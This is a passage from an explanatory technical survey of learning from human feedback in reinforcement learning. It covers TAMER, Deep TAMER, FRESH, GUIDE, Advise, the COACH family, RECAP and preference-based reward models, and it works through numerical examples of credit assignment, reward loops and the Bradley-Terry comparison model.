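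Nineteen people each trained Mountain Car agents for three runs of 20 attempts, with the first run as practice. Knox and Stone compared these agents with two versions of Sarsa, one tuned for the best total score after 3 attempts and the other after 20. On average, the TAMER agents consistently beat the version tuned for 3 attempts. They also beat the version tuned for 20 for the first five attempts, then performed about equally well. The agents of the five best trainers stayed ahead of both versions, while those of the five worst did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 attempts.

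The car experiment is the fairer comparison, because Sarsa used the same kind of model and its settings had been through at least fifty rounds of tuning. It also suggests that the trainer matters more than technical knowledge. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen, although four people are too few to be sure.

### Deep TAMER saves the presses

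*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to Atari *Bowling*, in which the agent sees only screen images. A neural network, trained beforehand on images from random play, compressed two consecutive images from 51,200 numbers to 100. A second, small network learned to predict the trainer's rating from those 100 numbers.

The other main change was a feedback store, which Warnell and colleagues call a feedback replay buffer. It holds every press, the time it arrived and all the steps it might apply to. A new press updates the model immediately, so that the trainer can see an effect, and every ten steps the software makes another update from a sample of saved presses. Trainers pressed a key about once every 25 steps, so in 100 steps the model received about four updates from new presses and ten from saved ones. A 15-minute session produced roughly 1,000 presses.

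Deep TAMER also differs from TAMER in comparing each step's prediction with the press separately and weighting the error by that step's credit. TAMER compares the press with the weighted sum of the predictions. With the Mountain Car credits and a press of +1, predictions of 4, 0 and 0 for the three credited steps would give TAMER an error of zero, since 0.25 × 4 = 1. Deep TAMER would push all three predictions towards 1.

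Nine people each trained a *Bowling* agent for 15 minutes, after a 10-minute practice session. On average, the agents overtook their trainers' own scores after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's score after 15. Six of the nine agents ended up playing better than their trainers, which is possible because judging a throw is easier than making one. Nine other people trained agents with the original TAMER, but those agents learned no useful policy in the same time. This comparison doesn't show how much the saved presses helped, because the original TAMER also used a linear model, which Warnell and colleagues considered the likely reason it failed.

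The agents' performance depended on the assumed delay. *Bowling* trainers tended to wait until the pins had fallen, 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. Warnell and colleagues had assumed that all delays from 0.2 to 4 seconds were equally likely, which puts about half of the probability between 2 and 4 seconds. Agents did worse when trained with a distribution from the 2009 paper that favours short delays and puts less than 1% of the probability in that range.

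### FRESH adds labels to the game's reward

In *FRESH*, Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020) avoided the problem of delay by having people judge recorded play. The software shows a person an attempt from a DQN agent's replay buffer, slowed down if necessary, and the person marks individual actions and states as good or bad. Each label belongs to the frame on the screen, so the system doesn't need to estimate which step the person meant. The labels go into a separate feedback buffer. For *Bowling*, the person first supplied 500 labels on random play and then added more every 30 games. After every 300 new labels, the software updated the feedback network using the whole feedback buffer.

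TAMER and Deep TAMER don't use the game's score at all. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes them as reward replacement for this reason. FRESH keeps the score and adds two learned terms to it:

reward = game reward + 0.2 × action term + 0.1 × state term.

The action term is 1 if the agent took the action that the feedback network rates highest, and the state term is 1 if the network predicts that the next state is good. Each term is otherwise 0. The network has ten outputs for each kind of prediction, each trained on a different random sample of the labels, and a term is also 0 if its ten outputs differ too much. A step that earns no points in the game can therefore receive a reward of 0.3.

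The replay buffer stores only the game's own reward, and FRESH adds the learned terms when it updates the policy, so changing the feedback network leaves no outdated rewards in the buffer. But the learned terms don't come from a potential function, so Ng and colleagues' guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy doesn't apply. Xiao and colleagues knew the agent might get stuck collecting these extra rewards, and added a penalty for steps on which the screen hardly changed.

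FRESH averaged 187 points in *Bowling*, 21.4% more than a human expert. Deep TAMER had reached about 180 after only 15 minutes of training. *Skiing* gives a better reason to combine both sources of reward, because FRESH matched a human expert's score there and did better than a policy that followed only the feedback network.

### Live ratings since TAMER

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) returns to live ratings. The trainer moves a mouse over a scale from bad to good, which gives every step a rating between −1 and 1. The system assumes that each rating arrives after a fixed delay, rather than a distribution of delays, of 2 seconds in a bowling game and 1 second in two maze games. It adds the ratings to the game's reward and uses a discount factor of 0.99, so, unlike TAMER, the agent also pursues future approval. A network learns to imitate the trainer's ratings and supplies them when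 the trainer leaves. Fifty people took part, and ten minutes of their ratings raised the agents' success rate by up to 30% compared with the same algorithm without ratings.

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, re-examined the saved ratings of these 50 people and found that the same person often gave very different ratings to nearly identical behaviour at different times. Knox and Stone had already suggested in 2009 that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, explain that COACH, a rival method, is based on a similar objection, that feedback depends on the agent's current policy. Changing standards are a particular problem when feedback is stored. In plain TAMER, new presses gradually override old ones, but a model trained on the whole store has to fit both the lenient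 ratings from the first minute and the strict ones from the last.

Ji and Chen compare only ratings that a person gave within the same five seconds. Each five-second window holds ten ratings, which make 45 pairs. If one piece of behaviour received 0.6 and another 0.2, the first counts as better. If the ratings differ by less than 5% of the range, the pair counts as a tie. The reward model learns from these comparisons instead of the ratings themselves.

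For the 15 people who did best on a set of cognitive tests, this worked better in all three games than fitting the scores directly. With all 50 people, it did slightly worse in one maze game. Ji and Chen then had the 50 people's reward models vote on each pair and trained a new model on the result. This version did best in every game, and in both maze games it also beat a detailed reward function written by experts.

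Feedback can come late because people choose to wait, as well as because they react slowly. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, studied experts who watch a simulated vehicle and take control when it makes mistakes. Some experts saw an error developing but waited to see whether the vehicle would recover. A policy can learn from a late takeover how to avoid the crash, but not how to avoid the earlier mistake. Their method compares stretches of driving that led to a takeover with stretches that didn't, to infer which actions to avoid. It also uses the experts' estimates of how long they waited. A trainer who holds back a rating causes the same problem, and a distribution based on reaction times would credit the wrong steps.

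*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) also reports an experiment relevant to TAMER's treatment of silence. In it, 44 people sorted crates in virtual reality beside a humanoid robot and rated whether the robot kept enough distance from others. One group was prompted for a rating after every third crate the robot delivered, and the other gave ratings whenever they wanted. The prompted group gave more ratings, an average of 9.22 per person compared with 5.24, and 93% of their ratings were positive, compared with 78% in the other group. But the voluntary ratings were a much better guide to how safe people said, in a questionnaire afterwards, that they had felt.

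The decision to give a rating may therefore carry information that regular prompts lose. But Coroiu and colleagues mention that the prompts may instead have encouraged approval by appearing just as the robot completed a task. The robot didn't learn from any of the ratings, so it remains unclear whether five voluntary ratings would train a better policy than nine prompted ones.

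## Ratings that change the policy directly: Advise and COACH

TAMER and its successors fit a model to the trainer's ratings and use it to guide the agent's actions. Without such a model, the simplest approach is to give each rating to an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm as if it were a reward from the environment. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) traces this approach to 2001 and reports that later studies found ratings more useful as information about the policy than as reward.

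### Praise the agent can collect again

Suppose a trainer wants an agent to walk three steps to a door. The trainer gives +2 for each step towards the door and −1 for each step back, and the discount factor is 0.9. Walking straight out earns

2 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 5.42,

and then the attempt ends. Stepping forwards and backwards forever earns

2 − 0.9 + 1.62 − 0.73 + … = 5.79.

An agent that maximises its return will therefore never leave the loop, although the trainer disapproved of every backward step. Researchers call this a positive reward cycle. A shaping reward caused the same problem when it taught an agent to ride a bicycle in loops, but a programmer can fix a shaping reward by deriving it from a potential function. To prevent the cycle, a trainer would have to punish every backward step about as strongly as they praised each forward one.

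In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues ran into such loops when they converted approval into reward in two small video games. In Frogger, where crossing the road safely earns 500 points, the agent could loop endlessly if an approval was worth more than 1 point and the feedback was rare or inconsistent. In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between two neighbouring squares until a ghost came close and drove it away.

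Rewarding only milestones doesn't prevent reward loops either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that should patrol the edge of a room. If it earns a reward at every corner and a penalty for crossing the middle, it will learn to stay at one corner and keep collecting the reward. TAMER avoids these loops by ignoring future approval, so the agent has no incentive to set up more praise.

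### Advise keeps a count of approvals

Griffith and colleagues developed an algorithm called Advise, which treats a label of "right" or "wrong" as evidence about which action is best. For each action in each state, it stores one whole number, Δ, the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals. It also uses an estimate of the trainer's consistency, C, which is the probability that a label is correct. The probability that the action is right is then

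P = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

This follows from Bayes' rule if the action is equally likely to be good or bad before any labels arrive. At C = 0.8, a good action is four times as likely as a bad one to be labeled "right", so each approval multiplies the odds by 4 and each disapproval divides them by 4. A count of +2 gives odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of about 0.94. Twelve approvals and ten disapprovals give the same result as two approvals alone. At C = 0.5, the labels are random, and the probability stays at 0.5 whatever the count.

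Advise also assumes that the trainer has exactly one best action in mind for each state, so approval of one action counts against the others. This turns the counts into a policy. The agent learns a second policy from the game's own reward, and Advise multiplies the two together and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. With C = 0.8 and three possible actions, this might give:

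| Action | Count | Policy from labels | Policy from game reward | Combined policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | +2 | 93% | 20% | 85% |
| Ahead | 0 | 6% | 50% | 13% |
| Right | −1 | 1% | 30% | 2% |

The labels never enter the return, so the agent does not increase its return by collecting more of them. In the corridor, repeated approval would only make the agent more likely to step forward.

The count also makes some corrections easy. If the trainer was less reliable than expected, an engineer can lower C and recompute every probability. The engineer can also reverse an accidental press by changing one count. But the count doesn't record when the labels arrived or what the agent was doing at the time.

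Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated trainer, which let them control how often labels came and how many were wrong. They scored each method relative to the same learner without feedback, which counts as 0. With a correct label after every action, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while treating the labels as reward scored 0.54 and 0.11. When labels came half the time and were correct 80% of the time, Advise still scored higher in Frogger, 0.22 compared with 0.05. In Pac-Man, Advise scored 0.13 and treating the labels as reward scored 0.17, a small difference compared with the variation between runs.

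The rival methods also needed more tuning, because the designers had to choose the value of an approval and how quickly its influence should fade. In a larger version of Frogger with 33,360 states, the rival methods were almost useless with their old settings, while Advise still helped. Advise has only one setting, C, which is the trainer's assumed consistency, but it can also be set wrongly. When the true consistency was 0.8, assuming 0.55 removed most of the benefit. Assuming 1.0 sped up learning in these games, but it makes the agent certain after a single approval, and Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy when feedback is rare.

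A separate count for every state is impractical when the state is a camera image, since the agent may never see exactly the same image twice. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz therefore trained a neural network to predict from the labels whether an action is right, and combined its output with a standard learning algorithm. On average, this matched or beat the methods they compared it with, again in simulation.

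### The same step after different behaviour

Advise assumes that a correct label depends only on the state and action. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people rate behaviour this way. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square by the fastest route that avoided the green squares. After each step, the trainer moved a slider from −50 to +50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

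The dog wasn't actually learning. In its first two attempts, it followed one of three fixed routes, depending on the group to which the trainer belonged. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the best route. In the third attempt, every dog took the detour. All the trainers therefore saw the same first step from the same square, but their ratings differed:

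| The dog's first two attempts | Mean rating of the step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Trainers tended to reward the detour when it was an improvement and punish it when it wasn't. The ratings of the "bad" group differed significantly from those of the "alright" and "good" groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Advise would add all these ratings to one count. If a trainer approved of the detour early in training and disapproved of it later, the two labels would cancel, even if each made sense when it was given.

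MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles an advantage. Suppose the bad route is worth 2, the detour 6 and the best route 10. The detour then has an advantage of +4 for a dog that always takes the bad route, and −4 for a dog that always takes the best route.

The argument also explains why trainers praise an agent less as it improves. Once the dog almost always takes the best route, the value of its policy is close to 10, so the advantage of that route is close to zero. Trainers may also get tired, but tiredness wouldn't explain why they gave ratings of opposite sign to the same step in the dog study.

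The match is only approximate. For a dog that always takes the detour, the detour has an advantage of zero, yet trainers in that group rated it −18.3 on average. The experiment is good evidence that ratings depend on the agent's policy, but weaker evidence that they equal its advantages.

### COACH uses the rating as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues built this idea into COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, the actor is the policy, and the critic is a second model that estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. COACH replaces the critic with the trainer. The basic update is the policy-gradient formula with the rating f in place of the advantage:

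change in weights = α × f × ∇ log π(a | s).

If the ratings equal the true advantages on average, this update follows the policy gradient, and the policy converges to a local optimum. To give exact advantages, a trainer would need to know the policy's probabilities, but the trainer can estimate these probabilities by watching the agent. When the trainer gives no rating, f is zero and the weights stay the same, so a satisfied trainer can stop pressing buttons and the agent will keep its current behaviour.

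COACH assumes a fixed delay of d steps, while TAMER spreads each press over a range of possible delays. In the robot experiments, the robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds and d was 6, so each rating applied to the action the robot had taken about 0.2 seconds earlier.

One action lasting 33 milliseconds is rarely what a trainer means to judge, so COACH also uses an eligibility trace, a running total of recent gradients in which older ones gradually fade. At each step, the algorithm updates the trace e and then the weights θ:

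e ← λe + ∇ log π(a | s), for the state and action d steps ago
θ ← θ + α × f × e.

The decay rate λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.95, the action d steps ago gets full weight, the action one step earlier gets 95% of that weight, and the action 14 steps earlier gets about half. For the robot, 14 steps take less than half a second. COACH can maintain several traces with different decay rates, so the trainer can judge either a brief movement or a long sequence.

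In the robot experiments, ratings of +1 and −1 used λ = 0.95, while a special rating of +4 used λ = 0.9999. With the slower decay, an action from two minutes earlier still has about 70% of its original weight. Each behaviour took less than two minutes to train, so a single +4 could reinforce almost everything the robot had done.

COACH does not store feedback. It keeps the policy, the last few steps and the traces. Each trace contains one number for every weight in the policy, and each number is a total over all recent steps, so nobody can later work out from the traces which action the trainer praised.

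### Training a TurtleBot

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. It could move forwards or backwards, turn either way, or do nothing. One of the researchers trained it with a Nintendo Wii controller to perform five behaviours with a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top:

- approach the ball when it was far away and back off when it was near
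- hide from the ball
- follow the ball
- go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder
- drive to the cylinder

COACH learned all five, and TAMER learned the first three. To teach the robot to go back and forth, the trainer first taught it to approach the ball and turn away once it was close, then did the same with the cylinder. The TAMER agent forgot some of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder, and drifted off course. For the last behaviour, the trainer used a method from animal training. After teaching the robot to follow the ball, the trainer used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, then gave a +4 to reinforce the whole approach. TAMER could not reinforce such a long sequence.

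The researchers also constructed a case in which praise reliably made TAMER unlearn a behaviour. They used many rapid presses, which added up to a large rating, to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball. They then taught it to drive forwards when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer praised this with a single press, it drove forwards.

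This happens because TAMER treats each rating as a target for its prediction. Suppose it predicts an approval of 5 for staying still and 3 for driving forwards. A rating of +1 for staying still lowers the prediction for that action, and once that prediction falls below 3, driving forwards ranks higher. In COACH, any positive rating for staying still, however small, makes that action more likely.

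The tests do not show how often either method would succeed with ordinary users. The only trainer was one of COACH's inventors, who deliberately rated the robot in the ways the algorithm was designed for, and the paper reports no success rates.

### When the ratings aren't advantages

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, examined what happens if trainers rate in other ways. They considered three kinds of feedback:

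- **Reward feedback** is the immediate reward for the action.
- **Policy feedback** is 1 if the action matches the policy the trainer has in mind, and 0 otherwise.
- **Advantage feedback** compares the action with the agent's current policy.

According to Shah and colleagues, the original COACH should converge under advantage feedback, as its inventors argued. It also converges to a policy under reward or policy feedback, but that policy may not be the best when future rewards count for less than immediate ones, because COACH has no discount factor.

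In their example, an agent can go left for a reward of 4 and then 10, or right for a reward of 10 and then 0. Going left has a discounted return of 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if the discount factor γ is above 0.6. COACH behaves as if γ were 1, so it goes left whatever the value of γ.

They therefore proposed E-COACH (episodic COACH), which starts each attempt with an empty trace, doesn't let the trace decay, and multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ. They proved that it converges under all three kinds of feedback, though possibly only to a local optimum or saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the policy could still improve.

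The proof for policy feedback assumes that an agent following the trainer's policy keeps receiving 1s forever. But if feedback in the corridor stops at the door, three correct steps are worth 2.71 at γ = 0.9, while pacing back and forth, with a 1 for every forward step and a 0 for every backward one, is worth 5.26. The pacing is another positive reward cycle, even though the trainer never praises a wrong step.

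### Deep COACH replays old ratings

The original COACH uses each rating once, which is inefficient when a neural network has to learn from images. Arumugam and colleagues' Deep COACH adds a feedback store made up of short windows of experience. Each window contains up to ten steps and ends with the step to which the trainer's rating of +1 or −1 applies. For every step, the software saves

- the state
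- the action
- the probability that the policy gave to the action at the time
- the feedback, which is zero except at the end of the window.

At every time step, the algorithm draws 16 windows at random, computes an eligibility trace for each, multiplies it by the window's rating, and averages the results into one update. To correct for changes in the policy since a window was recorded, it multiplies each step's gradient by an importance ratio, which is the action's current probability divided by its saved probability.

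If the agent turned left when that action had a probability of 0.5, and the current policy gives it 0.1, the ratio is 0.2 and the step counts a fifth as much as it did originally. If the current probability is 0.8, the ratio is 1.6. Each step has its own ratio, which avoids the long products of ratios that make old data hard to use for language models.

The theory behind these ratios requires the agent to sample its actions at random from the policy. Deep COACH instead always takes the most probable action, because trainers find random behaviour hard to judge. The correction is therefore only approximate.

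The importance ratio also can't change the old rating. A trainer may have given +1 for a detour when the agent usually did something worse. If the agent has since learned the best route, the dog study suggests that the trainer would now rate the detour negatively. The ratio reduces the influence of the old +1 as the detour becomes rarer, but the rating still pushes the policy towards the detour.

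Arumugam and colleagues tested Deep COACH in Minecraft, where the agent saw only screen images. As in Deep TAMER, part of the network had already learned to compress images collected during random play. Two of the researchers trained agents to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room clockwise. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 ratings. Early ratings were mostly negative, and the trainers gave fewer as the agent improved, as the advantage interpretation predicts.

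Deep TAMER also learned to reach the gold block, but it needed many ratings before its behaviour changed noticeably. On patrol, it stopped frequently, and in some trials it permanently forgot what it had learned. Deep COACH sometimes cut across the middle of the room late in training, but it usually recovered after a few more updates. Arumugam and colleagues blamed these lapses on forgetting caused by replay. Outdated stored ratings might have contributed, but the experiment didn't test this. The comparison is preliminary because it included only five trials of one task and three of the other, with no outside trainers.

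### Old corrections in D-COACH

A similar problem affects corrections, which indicate how an action should change. D-COACH has a confusingly similar name to Deep COACH, but comes from a different algorithm, Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans. Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks*, designed it for actions with a continuous range, such as steering. The trainer indicates only whether a value should be higher or lower, and the software adds or subtracts a fixed amount to produce a target:

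target = action taken + direction × fixed amount.

The policy then learns to output the target through ordinary supervised learning, without a reward. The software saves the state and the target in a buffer. *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019) explains that each new correction updates the network first, so that it takes effect immediately, and then a batch of saved corrections updates the network again.

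Replaying corrections from the buffer helped a lot in tests with a simulated trainer. An agent that did this learned more, even when 20% of its corrections were wrong, than an agent that received perfect corrections and used each only once. After about 75 minutes of corrections from an experienced human trainer, the agent averaged 903 points in a car-racing game that counts as solved at 900.

However, the buffers held only 200 corrections in a simple balancing task and 1,000 in the racing game. *Towards Corrective Deep Imitation Learning in Data Intensive Environments* (López Bosque, 2021) explains why they had to be small. Suppose the right steering value for a bend is 0.5 and the fixed amount is 0.2. The car steers at 0.1, the trainer asks for more, and the software saves a target of 0.3, although the trainer only indicated that 0.1 was too low. Later the car steers at 0.3, the trainer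 again asks for more, and the software saves a target of 0.5. The buffer now has two targets for the same bend, and replaying the older one pulls the policy back from 0.5 towards 0.3.

D-COACH deals with this by deleting the oldest corrections first. But a neural network that trains only on recent corrections tends to forget earlier parts of the task, so a small buffer limits how complicated a task it can learn.

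López Bosque's alternative, BD-COACH, saves the state, the original action and the direction of the correction. A second network learns from these records to predict how the trainer would correct any action. During replay, the algorithm runs the current policy on a saved state and updates it with the predicted correction. The old record that 0.1 was too low remains true however the car steers now. The policy can therefore learn from a much larger buffer, but the predicted corrections may be wrong. BD-COACH is also less direct, because the saved feedback trains a model of the trainer, whose predictions then update the policy.

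### Success labels and corrections for robots

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, has used human corrections to train a much larger policy, π∗0.6. This vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. The paper *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the training method, RECAP (RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies), which uses two kinds of human feedback.

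People judge each attempt on several measures of quality, which the researchers combine into one label of success or failure. A hand-written formula turns this label into rewards. Each step before the last gets a reward of −1, and the last step gets 0 if the attempt succeeded or a large penalty if it failed. The return from any point in a successful attempt is therefore minus the number of steps left, so the robot gets a higher return by finishing sooner.

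People also watch some of the attempts and take control of the robot when it makes a mistake. The system saves the whole attempt, including the robot's actions and the correction. The correction consists of the operator's movements, so unlike a saved target in D-COACH, it doesn't depend on how far off the robot's action was.

A separate network, the value function, learns from all the saved attempts to predict the return from any point in a task. RECAP then calculates the advantage of each action by looking 50 steps ahead:

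advantage = rewards over the next 50 steps + value after those steps − value now.

Suppose the value function predicts that folding a shirt will take another 1,000 steps. If it predicts 920 after 50 more steps, the advantage is −50 − 920 + 1,000 = +30, because the robot is 30 steps ahead of the prediction. If the robot instead drops a sleeve and the prediction is 1,010 after those 50 steps, the advantage is −60.

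RECAP reduces this number to one of two text labels, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". It usually sets the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's new attempts counts as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was already reliable but slow, only about 10% counts as positive. Actions in human corrections get the positive label whatever the value function predicts, on the assumption that the experts' corrections are good.

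The policy learns to reproduce all the saved actions, both good and bad, and takes the label as part of its input so that it learns to tell them apart. When the robot works on its own, the software supplies the positive label, and the policy produces the kind of action that had that label in training. This avoids policy-gradient updates, which are hard to apply to the model's method of generating movements.

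After each round of data collection, the researchers retrain the value function and the policy from their original pre-trained versions, using all the data for the task. They also recompute the advantage labels with the new value function. An action that was better than usual for an early policy can therefore be labelled "negative" later, whereas a saved +1 in Deep COACH stays +1. Labels on human corrections, however, always remain positive.

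### What RECAP improved

Amin and colleagues compared the final models with versions that had learned the same tasks from demonstrations but not from the robot's own attempts. RECAP more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final models succeeded more than 90% of the time on every main task except varied laundry. One ran an espresso machine for 13 hours, and another assembled boxes for real packaging in a factory.

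The human feedback was modest by the standards of language models. Espresso-making took one round, with 414 autonomous attempts and 429 that included corrections. For varied laundry, the researchers collected 450 autonomous attempts and 287 with corrections.

Amin and colleagues did not measure how much the corrections contributed to these results. They used none for T-shirts and shorts, because the robot was almost as fast as the human operators and useful corrections had become hard to make. Two rounds of 300 autonomous attempts still raised successes per hour by 50%. The researchers think corrections help fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it wouldn't find by itself, but are unlikely to improve subtler qualities such as speed. Taking control also disrupts the task, and even experts do it inconsistently.

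In another test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which it often failed. After two rounds of training, it succeeded 97% of the time. The main text attributes this to reinforcement learning without corrections, but the appendix lists several hundred attempts with corrections for the same experiment, so it is unclear whether success labels alone were enough.

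The method of updating the policy did matter. On the T-shirt task, Amin and colleagues trained other policies on the same data, one with PPO and one with a method that gives more weight to high-advantage actions. Both had far fewer successes per hour than RECAP. PPO was at a disadvantage because it is on-policy and needs fresh data, which is expensive to collect with real robots.

*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts RECAP to a humanoid robot for shops. Its model has separate parts for understanding a scene and controlling movement, but it treats feedback as RECAP does, counting human corrections as positive regardless of their estimated advantage. A clumsy correction will therefore count as a good example in every later round of training, unless someone finds the saved attempt and removes it.

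## Stored comparisons of video clips: Christiano et al. and PEBBLE

COACH learns only while a trainer is there to rate its actions. This is practical when a robot can learn a task in two minutes, but an agent may need thousands of hours of play to master an Atari game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues instead asked people to compare short video clips and fitted a reward model to their answers. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

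### Acting, asking and fitting

The system runs three processes at the same time:

- The policy acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm updates it to increase the reward that the reward model predicts.
- The software picks pairs of clips from the recorded attempts, each one or two seconds long, and asks a person which is better.
- The reward model trains on the answers collected so far and passes its latest weights to the process that trains the policy.

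People took three to five seconds to compare each pair of clips. Most of them were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They had instructions to judge only what happened in the clips and ignore whether one agent had more lives left than the other. This rule suits the reward model, which takes at most a few frames as input at a time and so couldn't learn a preference based on earlier events.

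The database stores each answer as two clips and a pair of numbers:

| Answer | Saved record |
|---|---|
| Left clip is better | clip 1, clip 2, (1, 0) |
| Right clip is better | clip 1, clip 2, (0, 1) |
| Tie | clip 1, clip 2, (0.5, 0.5) |
| Can't tell | nothing |

A saved clip is a sequence of observations and actions, so any later version of the reward model can score it again.

### From a comparison to a reward

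The person never gives a number for a single step, but the reward model has to produce one. The link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians developed in 1952 to turn paired comparisons into scores. The Elo ratings of chess players work in a similar way, with the difference between two ratings predicting who will win. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of the predicted rewards over the two clips. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

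P₁ = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

If the sums are 3 and 2, this gives 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4) ≈ 73%. Sums of 103 and 102 would give the same result, because only the difference matters. Comparisons can't determine where zero lies on the reward scale, so the software shifts the predicted rewards so that they average zero.

Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This changes the prediction to 0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 71%.

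Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss, which adds up the following over all saved records:

loss = −(μ₁ log P₁ + μ₂ log P₂),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two saved numbers and P₂ = 1 − P₁. At a prediction of 71%, the loss is 0.35 if the person chose clip 1 and 1.23 if they chose clip 2. For a tie it is 0.79, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.69 if the two sums were equal.

The allowance for random answers limits the effect of mistakes. Suppose the sums differ by 10 and someone presses the wrong key. The plain formula gives a loss of 10, and training would distort the reward model to reduce that loss. With the allowance, no answer has a probability below 5%, so the loss can't exceed 3.0.

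A comparison also doesn't identify the moment that made one clip better. The loss pushes up the predicted reward of every step in the preferred clip by the same amount and pushes down every step in the other. In Pong, a clip in which the agent wins a point also contains irrelevant paddle movements, but these appear about as often in rejected clips. Over many comparisons, the upward and downward pushes on these movements roughly cancel, while the upward pushes on the winning shot add up.

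Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. With single frames, the researchers would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results. Raters needed time to understand even a very short clip, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which this no longer took up most of the rating time.

### Choosing which clips to compare

Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random sample of the database, and used their average as the reward. To choose which pairs of clips people would compare, the software drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those on which the three models disagreed most. It would probably select a pair if the models gave clip 1 a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being preferred, but probably not if all three gave it 50%, since the clips might be equally good. Selecting pairs this way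 made results worse in some tasks.

In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained policy moving at random. The software then requested comparisons less often as training went on. In the Atari games, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 answers, so that answers about the agent's current behaviour carried enough weight.

### Results on robots and Atari games

To test the method, the researchers hid the true reward from agents in eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen because a reward model could have inferred the reward from it. They also removed the penalty for large torques from the robot tasks, including HalfCheetah, because people can't see torque in a video.

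With 700 human comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Human answers were between half as useful and just as useful as answers a program computed from the true reward, except in the task with a four-legged robot called Ant, where they were more useful. The instructions for that task asked people to prefer clips in which Ant stood upright, which turned out to be good reward shaping.

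Results on Atari were mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback did better than one trained on the game's score with a similar algorithm, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human feedback comes from a single training run, so small differences between games mean little.

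The method is most useful for behaviour that nobody knows how to score. In under an hour, Christiano and colleagues gave 900 answers that taught Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot, to do backflips and land upright. Another 800 answers taught HalfCheetah to run on one leg. Human time was no longer the main obstacle, at least for tasks of this size. They estimated that training an Atari agent cost about $25 in computing, while 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

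### Endless rallies in Pong

In another test, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. Some of the resulting Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots forever.

A beginner at Pong loses most points, so early clips probably taught the reward model more about missing the ball than about beating the opponent. The model's predictions were reasonable for the play in those clips. As the policy improved, it reached situations that no saved comparison covered, and it maximised a reward that captured only part of the game. If people keep comparing new clips during training, they can compare a clip of an endless rally with one of a winning shot and choose the winning shot.

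### Comparisons or ratings

Christiano and colleagues used comparisons because they found that people could compare clips much more consistently than they could score them. In their experiment on this point, a program, not people, gave the reward model either comparisons or each clip's exact total reward. In the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the totals were hard to predict. In the Atari games, where the software limited rewards to between −1 and 1, neither was consistently better.

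In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment with people. Their software shows one clip at a time, the person puts it in a class such as "bad" or "good", and the software saves the clip with its class. During training, the software ranks the clips by predicted return and sets boundaries so that each class has as many clips as the person put in it. If someone rated six of ten clips "bad", the boundary lies halfway between the sixth and seventh lowest predictions. The software then moves the predictions for misplaced clips towards the correct side of the boundary.

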